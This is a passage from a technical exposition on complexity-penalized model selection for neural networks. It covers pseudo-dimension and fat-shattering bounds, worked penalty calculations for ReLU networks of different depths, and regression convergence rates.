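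The hardest condition to meet is that f̂ₖ has the smallest training error in its class. Sometimes no function attains the minimum. If every input is positive and every target is 1, a sigmoid σ(ax) fits better as a grows but never fits perfectly. Anthony and Bartlett therefore allow the learner to stop within a multiple of 1/√n of the infimum. A more serious problem is that training usually follows the gradient, which in general leads only to a local minimum. Anthony and Bartlett note that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find the weights that give the fewest mistakes, even for a single threshold unit. Sterkenburg sets this optimization problem aside.

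The upper bound on the risk in Theorem 1 still holds under poor optimization if the penalty bounds the uniform gap, because a uniform bound covers whatever function the optimizer returns. The oracle inequality, however, requires f̂ₖ to minimize the training error in its class. If its training error is up to ηₖ above the minimum, the proof still works with ηₖ added inside the brackets. Since ηₖ can differ between classes, it can also change which class is selected. Suppose a small network has a penalized sum of 0.20, and a deeper one has a penalty of 0.10 and could reach a training error of 0.05, for a sum of 0.15. If the optimizer only reaches a training error of 0.12, the deeper network's sum is 0.22, and the rule rejects it because of poor training.

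Nested classes give a partial check on whether the optimizer has reached the minimum. Adding layers produces nested classes, as adding width does, because a sufficiently wide ReLU layer can pass on unchanged the outputs of the ReLU layer before it, which are never negative. If a larger network ends up with a higher training error than a smaller one it contains, the optimizer must have missed the larger network's minimum. Starting the larger network from the smaller one's solution and keeping the best weights found prevents this, but the result may still be far from the minimum the theorem requires.

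## A worked selection among networks with one, two and three hidden layers

Take three fully connected ReLU networks with 10 inputs, one output and 20 units in each hidden layer. The first has one hidden layer, the second two and the third three. For a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of w units, *Distributional Regression for Arbitrary Response Variables Using ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) gives the number of weights and biases as

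$$W = (d+1)w + (h-1)(w+1)w + (w+1),$$

which comes to 241, 661 and 1,081. That paper then bounds the pseudo-dimension with an unspecified universal constant, as *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* does for the gap between risk and training error. This is enough to prove a rate of convergence, but a selection needs actual numbers.

### The dimension bound, line by line

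The layer-by-layer theorem of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues specifies all its constants. For ReLUs, it bounds the dimension by V = L + S log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)), where S is the sum of the cumulative weight counts and R is the sum of the units' layer numbers.

| Quantity | One hidden layer | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers L | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Weights and biases in each layer | 220, 21 | 220, 420, 21 | 220, 420, 420, 21 |
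| Cumulative counts | 220, 241 | 220, 640, 661 | 220, 640, 1,060, 1,081 |
| Their sum S | 461 | 1,521 | 3,001 |
| Effective depth S/W | 1.91 | 2.30 | 2.78 |
| R | 22 | 63 | 124 |
| log₂(2eR) | 6.90 | 8.42 | 9.40 |
| log₂(4eR log₂(2eR)) | 10.69 | 12.49 | 13.63 |
| Bound V | 4,930 | 19,006 | 40,905 |

From the first network to the third, V grows by a factor of 8.3. The number of weights accounts for a factor of 4.5, the effective depth for 1.45 and the logarithm for 1.28.

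Small differences in convention change these bounds. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) restates the theorem with p = 2 for ReLUs, because it counts linear pieces where the original counts breakpoints. This raises the three bounds to 5,481, 20,773 and 44,344. The published 2019 version of the theorem covers the VC-dimension and bounds the pseudo-dimension through an enlarged network with one more parameter and one more layer. This makes a larger difference, giving about 7,700 instead of 4,930 for the smallest network. The enlarged network is unnecessary here, since the proof of the theorem also covers the pseudo-dimension.

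### Ten thousand examples

For classification, the dimension enters the penalty of Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi as

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{V\ln(2en/V)+\ln 4}{n}}.$$

With n = 10,000, the smallest network has a penalty of 1.09. A misclassification rate can't exceed 1, so the bound puts no useful limit on this network's risk. For two hidden layers the formula gives 1.41, and the growth-function bound inside it allows about e^19,975 labelings of 20,000 points, more than the 2^20,000, or about e^13,863, that exist. The formula does not apply to three hidden layers, because V exceeds the maximum of 2n that it requires.

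*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) says that a bound of this kind is meaningful only when the sample is much larger than the dimension. The penalty depends almost entirely on the ratio n/V. It falls below 1 at a ratio of about 2.7, which requires 13,200 examples for the first network, 50,900 for the second and 109,600 for the third. It is 0.63 at a ratio of 10, 0.25 at 100 and 0.09 at 1,000.

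### A million examples

With n = 1,000,000, all three penalties are below 1. To select a network, we also need the training errors. The table uses invented error rates of 20%, 12% and 10% for the trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers.

| Hidden layers | V ln(2en/V) | Penalty | Training error (invented) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 34,536 | 0.186 | 0.20 | 0.386 |
| Two | 107,501 | 0.328 | 0.12 | 0.448 |
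| Three | 200,011 | 0.447 | 0.10 | 0.547 |

The rule selects the network with one hidden layer, although the network with two makes 40% fewer mistakes on the training data. The search term √(2 ln k/n) adds at most 0.0015 to any sum and does not change the selection.

The second network's penalty exceeds the first's by 0.142, so the second would be selected only if its training error were below 0.058. The third cannot be selected, because its penalty exceeds the first's by 0.261, which is more than the first network's training error.

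With probability at least 95%, the selected network has a risk of at most 0.388, of which 0.002 allows for the chance of an unlucky sample. This guarantee is modest, since a coin toss would have a risk of 0.5.

More data would change the selection even if the training errors stayed the same. The network with two hidden layers would be selected once there were about 4.2 million examples, and the one with three once there were about 80 million.

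For regression with clipped outputs and squared loss, the loss classifiers have a slightly larger dimension, which gives penalties of 0.189, 0.330 and 0.449. These differ too little from the classification penalties to matter here.

### How many examples a small penalty needs

The smallest penalty falls to 0.05 when n is about 4,000 times V. For the network with 241 weights, that is 19.7 million examples, or roughly 80,000 per weight. To reach the same penalty, the second network needs about 76 million examples and the third about 163 million.

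Rules of thumb require far fewer examples than the formula does. In a lecture on the VC-dimension, Abu-Mostafa recommends at least ten times as many examples as the dimension. The penalty is still 0.63 at that ratio, so the formula would not justify the advice. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler (1989) suggest about ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy. They reach this figure by ignoring the constants and logarithms in their theorem, and they note that the rule, which Widrow proposed in 1987, seems to work fairly well in practice.

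For the smallest network, Baum and Haussler's rule of ten examples per weight gives 2,410 examples, while a penalty of 0.1 requires about 4.2 million, roughly 1,700 times as many. The rule divides by the accuracy parameter 0.1 once and the penalty formula divides by it twice, which accounts for a factor of 10. The dimension bound is about 20 times the number of weights, and the logarithm in the penalty contributes a further factor of 8.4. The factor of 10 reflects a different kind of guarantee, but much of the rest may come from loose bounds in the proofs.

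Published calculations give a similar result. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained ReLU networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. For networks with one, two and three hidden layers of 600 units, they report upper bounds on the VC-dimension of 26, 66 and 121 million, using a formula Bartlett had sent them. The theorem used in this section gives about 15, 38 and 70 million. All of these bounds are at least hundreds of times too large for the sample, and Dziugaite and Roy conclude that data-independent bounds are vacuous here by several orders of magnitude. Yet the three networks misclassified only 1.8%, 1.6% and 1.3% of the test images.

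### Looser versions of the same penalty

Several other penalties are just as valid as the one above but larger. The simplest change replaces V ln(2en/V) with V ln(2n), which Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi use in their final risk bound because it is shorter to write. With a million examples, the penalties become 0.267, 0.525 and 0.770. Even the network with two hidden layers can then no longer be selected, whatever its training error, because its penalty is 0.258 above the smallest network's.

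The constant in the exponent of the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality also varies between sources. The penalty above uses ε²n, but Abu-Mostafa states the inequality with ε²n/8, which multiplies every penalty by √8, to 0.53, 0.93 and 1.26. With the constant 72 from Anthony and Bartlett's Theorem 13.6 in front of V ln(2en/V), the penalties are 1.58, 2.78 and 3.79. The bound is then vacuous for all three networks at a million examples, and the smallest network's penalty drops below 1 only at about 2.9 million.

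The penalties also depend on which dimension theorem is used. The older bound of order WL log W + WL², with the constants Anthony and Bartlett give, puts the dimensions at about 18,200, 90,600 and 220,900 for one, two and three hidden layers. The penalties are then 0.32, 0.61 and 0.84.

Replacing the ReLUs with sigmoid units has by far the largest effect. The best explicit bounds are then about 27 million, 746 million and 4.4 billion. A million examples are too few for the penalty formula to apply to any of these networks. The smallest network would need about 73 million examples for a penalty below 1, and about 109 billion for a penalty of 0.05.

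### Tighter versions

Using the growth-function count directly also improves on the first calculation, without any new assumption about the data. At a million examples, the penalties are 0.078, 0.141 and 0.198. Adding these to the invented training errors now gives 0.278, 0.261 and 0.298, so the rule selects two hidden layers.

Counting bits does better still. With 32-bit weights the class has at most 2^(32W) functions, so Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound apply without any dimension, and the penalty is

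$$\sqrt{\frac{32\,W\ln 2}{2n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{11.1\,W}{n}}.$$

This gives 0.052, 0.086 and 0.109, about a quarter of the original penalties. Counting bits gives a smaller penalty even for the smallest network, where 32W is 7,712 and V is only 4,930, because the dimension has to be multiplied by a logarithm of about 7 to bound the growth function, while the number of functions needs no such conversion. The inequality for a finite class also has an exponent twice as large. The rule again selects two hidden layers, and the 95% guarantee on its risk falls from 0.388 to 0.208, provided that this penalty was chosen before looking at the data.

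The bit count also does not depend on the activation function, so a sigmoid network with 241 weights of 32 bits each has the same penalty as the ReLU network, 0.052. The bound for sigmoid networks with exact real weights, by contrast, required billions of examples. For networks this small, that requirement is so large mostly because the bound allows infinitely precise weights.

### Scaling the penalties

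Someone who believes that worst-case penalties are ten times too large might multiply them by 0.1. No theorem behind these numbers justifies this, but it is a useful test. The penalties become 0.019, 0.033 and 0.045, the sums become 0.219, 0.153 and 0.145, and the rule selects three hidden layers.

| Penalty at n = 1,000,000 | One hidden layer | Two | Three | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 72 | 1.58 | 2.78 | 3.79 | One |
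| Exponent ε²n/8 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 1.26 | One |
| Older dimension bound | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.84 | One |
| V ln(2n) | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.77 | One |
| V ln(2en/V) | 0.186 | 0.328 | 0.447 | One |
| Growth function directly | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.198 | Two |
| 32-bit weights | 0.052 | 0.086 | 0.109 | Two |
| V ln(2en/V), multiplied by 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.033 | 0.045 | Three |

If we multiply the penalties from V ln(2en/V) by a common factor a, the rule selects one hidden layer for a above 0.56, two for a between 0.17 and 0.56, and three for a below 0.17. The selection therefore depends on the size of the penalties, which the calculation does not determine. For the smallest network alone, the penalties in the table range from 0.019 to 1.58.

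The three networks rank in the same order in every row. The true tolerances must have this order too, because the three classes are nested and the largest gap between risk and training error in a class cannot shrink when the class gains functions. The risks need not follow it. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiment, the deeper networks had larger bounds but lower test errors.

When classes are not nested, even the order of their penalties can depend on the method used to calculate them. A network with a single hidden layer of 110 units has 1,321 weights, while the network with three hidden layers has 1,081. The layer-by-layer theorem nevertheless gives the wide network a smaller dimension bound (about 34,100, against 40,905 for the deep one) and therefore a smaller penalty (0.416 against 0.447). Counting bits reverses the order, with penalties of 0.121 for the wide network and 0.109 for the deep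 one. Choosing between width and depth at similar numbers of weights is therefore less reliable than choosing how many layers to stack.

Some selections stay the same under all these changes. If the training errors had been 0.05, 0.04 and 0.035, every row of the table, including the last, would give one hidden layer. Recomputing the selection with the smallest and the largest defensible penalty takes a few lines of arithmetic, and if both give the same network, the constants do not affect the selection for that data set.

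## Choosing depth and width from the sample size in regression

For regression with squared loss, penalties can shrink like 1/n instead of 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors. Theorists use this rate to choose a network's size for n examples before training it. The choice depends on how fast the approximation error falls and the pseudo-dimension rises as the network grows.

### Why the square root disappears

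Write m(x) for the mean of Y given X = x. This function, called the regression function, has the lowest squared risk of all functions. Suppose predictions and targets lie in [0, 1], and compare a network's function f with m on a single example:

$$g = (f(X)-Y)^2-(m(X)-Y)^2 = \big(f(X)-m(X)\big)\big(f(X)+m(X)-2Y\big).$$

The mean of g is the excess risk of f, r = 𝔼(f(X) − m(X))². The last factor is at most 2 in absolute value, so the variance of g is at most 4r. If f is close to m, then g varies little between examples, and its sample average ĝ estimates r very accurately.

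Hoeffding's inequality ignores the variance, but Bernstein's inequality uses it. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ,

$$r \le \hat g+\sqrt{\frac{8rt}{n}}+\frac{4t}{3n}.$$

The square root is at most r/2 + 4t/n. Moving r/2 to the left side gives r ≤ 2ĝ + 11t/n.

For this to hold for M functions at once with failure probability δ, t has to be ln(M/δ). For a class with pseudo-dimension V, the logarithm of the cover's size is of order V log n, so the last term is of order V log n / n. Extending the bound from a finite list to the whole class takes an argument like the one with the second sample. The trained function has the smallest training error in its class, so its ĝ is no larger than that of the best function in the class. On average, the excess risk is therefore at most twice the approximation error plus a term of order V log n / n. Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On Deep Learning as a Remedy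 for the Curse of Dimensionality*, use a bound of this form with an extra factor of (log n)², which lets them include unbounded targets such as those with normal noise.

### A smaller penalty

The penalty for squared loss can thus be proportional to V log n / n. Doubling V doubles this penalty but increases the earlier penalties only by a factor of √2. Quadrupling the number of examples divides the squared-loss penalty by nearly four.

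Barron (1994), in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, gives such a penalty with an explicit constant. If targets and clipped predictions lie in [0, 1], the rule minimizes

$$\hat R(f)+\lambda\,\frac{\ell(f)}{n},$$

where ℓ(f) is the length of a code that picks out f among all the candidates, counting each bit as ln 2. The constant λ has to exceed 5/3. The risk bound is a multiple of the best trade-off between approximation error and penalty, and the multiple is 7 for λ = 2 and 2.5 for λ = 3.

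A network with W weights of 32 bits each has a code of length 32W ln 2. With λ = 2 and a million examples, the penalties for the earlier networks with one, two and three hidden layers are 0.011, 0.029 and 0.048. The penalties from counting bits for a general loss were 0.052, 0.086 and 0.109. If the invented training errors of 0.20, 0.12 and 0.10 were squared errors, the sums of error and penalty would be 0.211, 0.149 and 0.148. The rule would narrowly select three hidden layers, whereas it selected two with the larger penalties.

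With the smaller penalty, the sum of training error and penalty no longer bounds the risk, because noise in the targets still makes the training error fluctuate by order 1/√n. But the noise term (m(X) − Y)² is the same for every network, so it cancels when we compare them, and the smaller penalty is good enough for choosing a network.

### Balancing approximation and dimension

Suppose the target m has smoothness s on the cube [0, 1]ᵈ, which means roughly that its derivatives up to order s are bounded. Fully connected ReLU networks with L layers of N units have W ≈ N²L weights, so the bound of order WL log W on their pseudo-dimension is about (NL)², up to a logarithmic factor.

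We can estimate how well such networks approximate m by dividing the cube into Kᵈ small cubes of side 1/K. On each small cube, a Taylor polynomial is within order K⁻ˢ of m. The network has to find the small cube containing the input and retrieve its polynomial's coefficients. Bit extraction lets it store about (NL)² coefficients, so Kᵈ can be about (NL)². The error is then of order (NL)^(−2s/d), and the squared error is of order (NL)^(−4s/d). *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions* (Yang and Fan, 2026) proves this rate without logarithmic factors for a broad family of smooth functions.

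The pseudo-dimension also limits how well a class can approximate smooth functions. A function can have a bump at the center of each of the Kᵈ cubes, each pointing up or down, and still satisfy the smoothness condition if the bumps have a height of order K⁻ˢ. A class that approximates all these functions with an error smaller than that height takes every pattern of signs at the centers, so its pseudo-dimension is at least Kᵈ. Networks with a pseudo-dimension of about (NL)² therefore cannot achieve an approximation error below order (NL)^(−2s/d), up to a logarithm.

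Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess risk is at most about

$$(NL)^{-4s/d}+\frac{(NL)^2}{n}.$$

The first term falls as the network grows and the second rises. They are equal when

$$NL = n^{d/(4s+2d)},\qquad\text{and each is then}\qquad n^{-2s/(2s+d)}.$$

Stone proved in 1982 that no method can guarantee a better rate for all targets of smoothness s. This best worst-case rate is called the minimax rate.

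With d = 10, s = 2 and n = 1,000,000, the exponent of n in the formula for NL is 10/28, so NL is about 139. The two error terms are about 0.019 each. Other values of s give very different sizes:

| Smoothness s | NL | Each error term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 139 | 0.019 |
| 4 | 46 | 0.002 |

### When the smoothness is unknown

To set the network's size in advance, we have to know the target's smoothness s, and a wrong guess can make the error much larger. If s = 4 but we plan for s = 1, the estimation error is about 0.1, nearly fifty times the achievable error. If s = 1 but we plan for s = 4, the approximation error is about 0.22, roughly twice the achievable 0.1.

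A penalty of order (NL)² log n / n does not depend on s. The oracle inequality compares the selected network with networks of every size on the list, including the size that suits the true s. The rule is therefore adaptive, meaning that it attains the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithms, for every s at once. It requires training networks of many sizes instead of one network whose size is fixed in advance.

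Barron's paper has both versions for one hidden layer of k sigmoid units. Its measure of regularity is not s but a number C, the average frequency in the target's Fourier representation weighted by magnitude. (Strictly it is an integral and not an average, since the magnitudes need not sum to one.) The approximation error is of order C²/k and the estimation error of order (kd/n) log n. They balance when k is about C√(n/(d log n)), and the risk is then of order

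$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}.$$

With d = 10, n = 1,000,000, C = 10 and all constants set to 1, this gives about 850 hidden units and an error of 0.12. The exponent of n does not depend on d, but C can, and it grows exponentially with d for many functions that depend only on the distance from a center.

If C is unknown, the rule tries C = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and adds 2 ln(1 + C) to the code length to account for the search. It adds a similar term for the number of units. Barron proves that the penalized choice has a risk of the same order as if C had been known. The proof restricts the weights to a grid so that the codes have finite length, and requires an activation function with bounded slope.

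Krzyżak and Linder (1998), in *Radial Basis Function Networks and Complexity Regularization in Function Learning*, remove both restrictions for networks whose hidden units respond to the distance between the input and a center. They derive their penalty from covering numbers on the sample, so the weights can vary continuously and the activation can be discontinuous. They restrict the weights only by bounding the sum of the absolute values of the output weights.

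Their paper also reduces the penalty from order √(k log n / n) for a general loss to order k log n / n for squared loss. The reduction uses the convexity of the union of their classes over all k, which holds because an average of two networks is itself a larger network. Balancing the smaller penalty against an approximation error of order 1/k gives a risk of order (log n / n)^(1/2), the same as Barron's. The larger penalty would give only (log n / n)^(1/3).

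*Adaptive regression estimation with multilayer feedforward neural networks* (Kohler and Krzyzak, 2004) addresses the adaptive problem for networks with more than one hidden layer. According to Bauer and Kohler, Kohler and Krzyzak also showed in 2005 that networks with two hidden layers can exploit structure in the target m. If m is a sum of functions that each depend on at most d* of the d inputs and have smoothness s ≤ 1, the rate is n^(−2s/(2s+d*)) up to a logarithmic factor, with d* replacing d in the exponent.

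Kohler and Krzyżak (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Based on Hierarchical Interaction Models*, extended this to targets computed in several stages, where each function takes at most d* inputs. Their estimators require knowing s, d* and the structure of the target. For their estimator built from splines (smoothly joined polynomials), they note that splitting the sample gives the same rate when s is unknown. Bauer and Kohler removed the condition s ≤ 1 for networks. With d* = 2, s = 2 and a million examples, the rate is 0.0001, compared with 0.019 for ten unstructured inputs.

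### Rates proved in 2025 and 2026

Yang and Fan's regression theorem covers target functions that are smoother in some directions than in others. It replaces s/d by s̃, where 1/s̃ is the sum of 1/sⱼ over the d directions. Suppose a function of ten inputs has smoothness 2 in two directions and 20 in the other eight. Then s̃ is about 0.71. With a million examples, NL is 17 and the error is 0.0003, compared with 139 and 0.019 for a function with smoothness 2 in all ten directions. The theorem assumes that the observed target values have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution, that the fitted network minimizes the training error, and that its predictions are cut off at a multiple of log n.

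The theorem also contains powers of log n, which change its values substantially. For s = 2, d = 10 and a million examples, the size rule multiplies 139 by (ln n)^(−1.43), which gives an NL of about 3 if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1. A network that small would not be practical for this problem. The error bound multiplies 0.019 by (ln n)^1.14, which gives 0.39.

Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, removes the logarithms from the regression error, leaving order n^(−2s/(2s+d)). Earlier constructions stored each Taylor coefficient separately, using about log K digits for each. Because the target is smooth, the coefficients of neighboring cubes are related, so Nagler's network stores only their higher-order differences, which take one digit each, and rebuilds the coefficients from them. This improves the approximation error to (N²L²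 log N)^(−s/d).

The theorem assumes normal noise, clipped outputs and weights between −1 and 1. Because the weights are bounded, the proof can use covering numbers of the whole class in place of the pseudo-dimension. The size rule sets N²L² log N to about n^(d/(2s+d)), which is 19,300 in the example. A width of 20 and a depth of 4 give a value close to that. The theorem then multiplies both width and depth by an unspecified constant A.

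The same kind of balance appears in *Deep Learning for Markov Chains* (Qu, Blanchet and Glynn, 2025), which trains networks to satisfy equations for quantities such as the expected time until a queue empties. The paper shows that if the solution has smoothness s, clipped ReLU networks reach the rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to logarithmic factors, multiplied by a factor that measures how well-conditioned the equation is.

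All three theorems assume that s is known when the size is set, so they show what a well-chosen size can achieve but not how to find it from data.

Heavy-tailed noise changes the rates. Shen, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Nonparametric Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, replace squared loss with losses less sensitive to outliers, such as the absolute error. If the target variable has only a finite p-th moment and the smoothness s is at most 1, the excess risk under these losses is of order n^(−(1−1/p)s/(s+d)), up to logarithms. For p = 2, s = 1 and d = 10, the exponent is 0.045, compared with 0.167 in the squared-loss theorems.

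### Unknown constants

A rate determines how the network's size should grow with n but not the size itself, so the same balance can lead to different networks. A network with ten hidden layers of 14 units has an NL of 140 and an (NL)² of 19,600. With ten inputs, its pseudo-dimension is at most 217,000 by the explicit bound of Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, which is eleven times (NL)². If we instead choose a network whose explicit bound is close to 19,300, we could use two hidden layers of 20 units, which give a bound of 19,006 but an NL of only 40.

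The error bounds have unknown constants too. Shen and colleagues object that many earlier bounds contain a factor aᵈ with a at least 2, which is at least 1,024 for ten inputs. Yang and Fan acknowledge that their constant may grow exponentially with d. The bounds of Shen and colleagues improve on this by growing more slowly than d itself for networks of moderate size, and the constants in Nagler's approximation theorem grow only like a power of d. However, knowing that a constant grows like a power of d does not give the numerical value needed in a penalty.

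Bauer and Kohler's theorem sets the network's size to a constant times a power of the sample size n, but requires only that the constant be sufficiently large, so it doesn't determine a specific size for a given n. In their simulations, with 100 or 200 examples, they trained networks of many sizes on four fifths of the data and used the rest to choose among them. The selected networks did well, and on one target with ten inputs and 200 examples, their error was about a seventh of the best competitor's. These results support the type of network they propose, but they don't test the formula for its size, because the sizes were chosen using the data.

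### The exact minimizer

Like the oracle inequality, the rate theorems assume that training finds the smallest training error in the class, but they still hold if it comes close. Kohler and Krzyżak note that coming within about 1/n of the minimum is enough. Nagler allows a gap as large as the final error rate, which is 0.019 in the example with a million observations, where 1/n is 0.000001.

This helps only if training gets that close, and none of these theorems shows that it does. Qu and colleagues, for example, train by stochastic gradient descent, but their theorem applies to the minimizer.

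### Many shapes with the same rate

Balancing the two error terms fixes the product NL but not the width N and depth L separately. For example, NL = 140 allows 2 layers of 70 units, 10 layers of 14 or 20 layers of 7. These networks have about 9,800, 1,960 and 980 weights, but the same (NL)². Sparse networks with few layers also reach the rate, because they approximate less efficiently for their number of units but have a proportionally lower pseudo-dimension. In every case, the two error terms are V^(−2s/d) and V/n, where V is the pseudo-dimension, so V should be about n^(d/(2s+d)).

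Han, Yu and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion with covering numbers in *Depth Selection for Deep ReLU Nets in Feature Extraction and Generalization*. Beyond a certain minimum depth, networks of many depths attain nearly optimal rates, and the deeper ones need fewer free parameters. They argue that a best depth still exists in practice because training becomes harder as depth increases, and their experiments support this. If so, the choice between shapes depends on the optimization error, which the rate theorems leave out. Nagler sees the freedom to choose the shape as an advantage, since the theorem holds for any combination of width and depth with the right product.

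The symmetry between width and depth depends on the target having limited smoothness. *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Lai, Sun and Wang, 2026) studies analytic targets, which have derivatives of every order and equal their Taylor series near each point. No network of width N and depth L can guarantee an error below order N^(−2L) for these targets. Doubling the depth squares this limit, while doubling the width divides it by 4ᴸ. Lai and colleagues construct networks that come close to the limit and obtain nearly minimax rates for regression. However, the width has to grow roughly like Lᵈ to come close, where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs and a depth of 3, that is about 59,000 units per layer.

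## Penalizing the size of the weights instead of their number

Most of the penalties discussed so far depend on how many weights a network has, not how large they are. The pseudo-dimension doesn't depend on size either, because a function counts as above its threshold whether it exceeds the threshold by 1 or by a billionth. A network with very many small weights may produce every pattern of outputs above and below the thresholds on a large set of points, but the outputs differ from the thresholds only by tiny amounts. Fitting noise of ordinary size requires larger changes in the output, so such a network can have a huge pseudo-dimension and still have a training error close to its risk.

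### Shattering with a margin

The fat-shattering dimension, which Kearns and Schapire introduced in 1994, counts only points that the functions clear by a fixed margin γ > 0. A class F γ-shatters the points x₁, …, xₘ if there are thresholds r₁, …, rₘ such that, for every pattern of "above" and "below", some f in F has

$$f(x_i)\ge r_i+\gamma \text{ at the points marked "above"},\qquad f(x_i)\le r_i-\gamma \text{ at the others}.$$

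The fat-shattering dimension at margin γ is the largest m for which some set of m points can be shattered with margin γ. It never exceeds the pseudo-dimension, and it never decreases as γ shrinks. It tends to the pseudo-dimension as γ tends to zero, because finitely many functions are enough to shatter a finite set, and a small enough margin works for all of them.

A margin makes a difference only if something limits the weights. In the earlier table of eight patterns for a single hidden ReLU, every function is at least 0.5 above or below each of its thresholds, so the class shatters the three points at margin 0.5. Multiplying the output weight and bias by ten multiplies every function by ten, and with thresholds ten times as large, the class shatters the same points at margin 5. Anthony and Bartlett prove that any class closed under such scaling has the same fat-shattering dimension at every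 margin, equal to its pseudo-dimension.

Now limit the output weights. Take one input, a non-decreasing activation with values between −1 and 1, and output weights whose absolute values sum to at most V. As x moves along the line, each hidden unit rises or falls by at most 2 in total, so the output's movements up and down add up to at most 2V. Suppose the class shatters m points at margin γ, and let f and g be the functions for the two alternating patterns (above, below, above, … and the reverse). Then f − g is at least 2γ at every odd point and at most −2γ at every even one, so it moves by at least 4γ between neighbors. Together f and g can move by at most 4V, which gives

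$$m \le 1+\frac{V}{\gamma}.$$

With V = 2 and γ = 0.1, the class shatters at most 21 points, even with a million hidden units. Its pseudo-dimension is infinite with unlimited hidden units, because its functions only need to pass above and below the thresholds by arbitrarily small amounts.

### Why the number of hidden units drops out

For d inputs and margin ε, Anthony and Bartlett prove that the fat-shattering dimension is at most of order

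$$(d+3)\Big(\frac{V}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\ln\frac{V}{\varepsilon}.$$

Here V also includes the output bias and is at least 1. The weights into the hidden units can have any size, and the number of hidden units does not appear in the bound. The result goes back to Bartlett's conference paper *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, whose full version appeared in 1998.

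The proof replaces a large network with a small random one. The network's output divided by V is a weighted average of hidden units, some with their signs reversed, and possibly the zero function. If we draw k of these functions at random, each with probability equal to its share of the average, and multiply their plain average by V, the expected result is the original network, and the variance at each data point is at most V²/k. At least one possible draw has a mean squared error no larger than the expected one, so some network of k equally weighted units is within V/√k of the original in root-mean-square distance over the data points. Coming within ε/2 takes k = 4V²/ε² units. For V = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is 1,600 units, even if the original network has a million.

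A hidden unit is a non-decreasing function of a linear one, so the class of hidden units has pseudo-dimension at most d + 1. A finite list therefore covers all possible hidden units, and the logarithm of its length is of order d, up to logarithmic factors. Each small network uses k units from the list, which multiplies that logarithm by k. If a class shatters m points at margin ε, its covering number on those points at distance ε/16 is at least e^(m/8), because functions for different patterns are mostly far apart. Comparing this lower bound with the upper bound for small networks gives the bound on m.

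The sum of the absolute weights has to be small, and bounding each weight individually does not ensure this. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (2025) constructs ReLU networks of fixed depth, with on the order of m weights, that shatter m points at margin 1 even though no weight into a unit with N inputs exceeds 1/√N. With N = 10,000, each weight is at most 0.01, but the absolute values can still sum to 100.

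### The penalty and weight decay

For classification, the norm penalty goes with a stricter training error. Let R̂_γ(f) be the fraction of training examples that f gets wrong or gets right by less than γ. The rule in Anthony and Bartlett's Theorem 15.4 chooses V, γ and f together to minimize, within 1/n,

$$\hat R_\gamma(f)+\sqrt{\frac{c}{n}\Big(\frac{V^2d}{\gamma^2}\,\ln^2 n\,\ln\frac{V}{\gamma}+\ln\frac{V}{\gamma\delta}\Big)}.$$

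The guarantee has the same form as in the theorem for the number of weights, except that the expected margin error replaces the smallest risk in the upper bound. The constants are again unspecified. Doubling V or halving γ roughly doubles the penalty, which does not depend on the number of hidden units.

Suppose the targets are ±1 and the average squared error on the training set is 0.04. As Bartlett points out, at most 0.04/(1 − γ)² of the examples can then fall short of margin γ, which is 5% for γ = 0.1 and 16% for γ = 0.5. With ten inputs, V = 2, a million examples and c = 1, the penalty is 1.51 for γ = 0.1 and 0.21 for γ = 0.5. Adding the fraction and the penalty gives a bound of about 0.37 for γ = 0.5, but for γ = 0.1 the sum exceeds 1, so the bound is useless. Regression with squared loss needs no margin in the training error, because the inequality that bounds the gap uses the covering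 number directly.

Anthony and Bartlett call this rule qualitatively similar to weight decay, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training error. They also mention early stopping as a similar method, since a few small steps from a starting point near zero leave the weights small. The theorem does not cover weight decay exactly, because the penalty in the theorem uses the absolute values of the output weights only.

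For ReLUs the link is closer. Multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights by t > 0 and dividing its outgoing weight by t leaves the function unchanged. If the outgoing weight is a and the incoming weights have length ‖w‖, the sum of squares a² + ‖w‖² is at least 2|a|‖w‖, with equality when |a| = ‖w‖. A unit with |a| = 8 and ‖w‖ = 0.5 contributes 64.25, and rescaling both to 2 reduces this to 8. With one hidden layer, weight decay therefore amounts to penalizing the sum of |a|‖w‖ over the hidden units.

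### The cost of depth

Anthony and Bartlett extend the bound to L layers by limiting every unit's absolute weights to a sum of at most V, including those in the first layer. If the inputs and activations lie between −1 and 1 and the activation has slope at most 1, as tanh does, the fat-shattering dimension is at most

$$4\Big(\frac{32}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{2L}(2V)^{L(L+1)}\ln(2d+2).$$

The exponents come from repeating the sampling argument at each layer. Write Eᵢ(ε) for the logarithm of the covering number after i layers. A unit in layer i is close to an average of about (V/ε)² units from below, but these must be accurate to about ε/V, because the weighted sum can multiply their errors by V. So

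$$E_i(\varepsilon)\approx\Big(\frac{V}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2E_{i-1}\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{V}\Big).$$

Over L layers this produces the factors (V/ε)², (V²/ε)², …, (V^L/ε)², whose product is V^(L(L+1))/ε^(2L).

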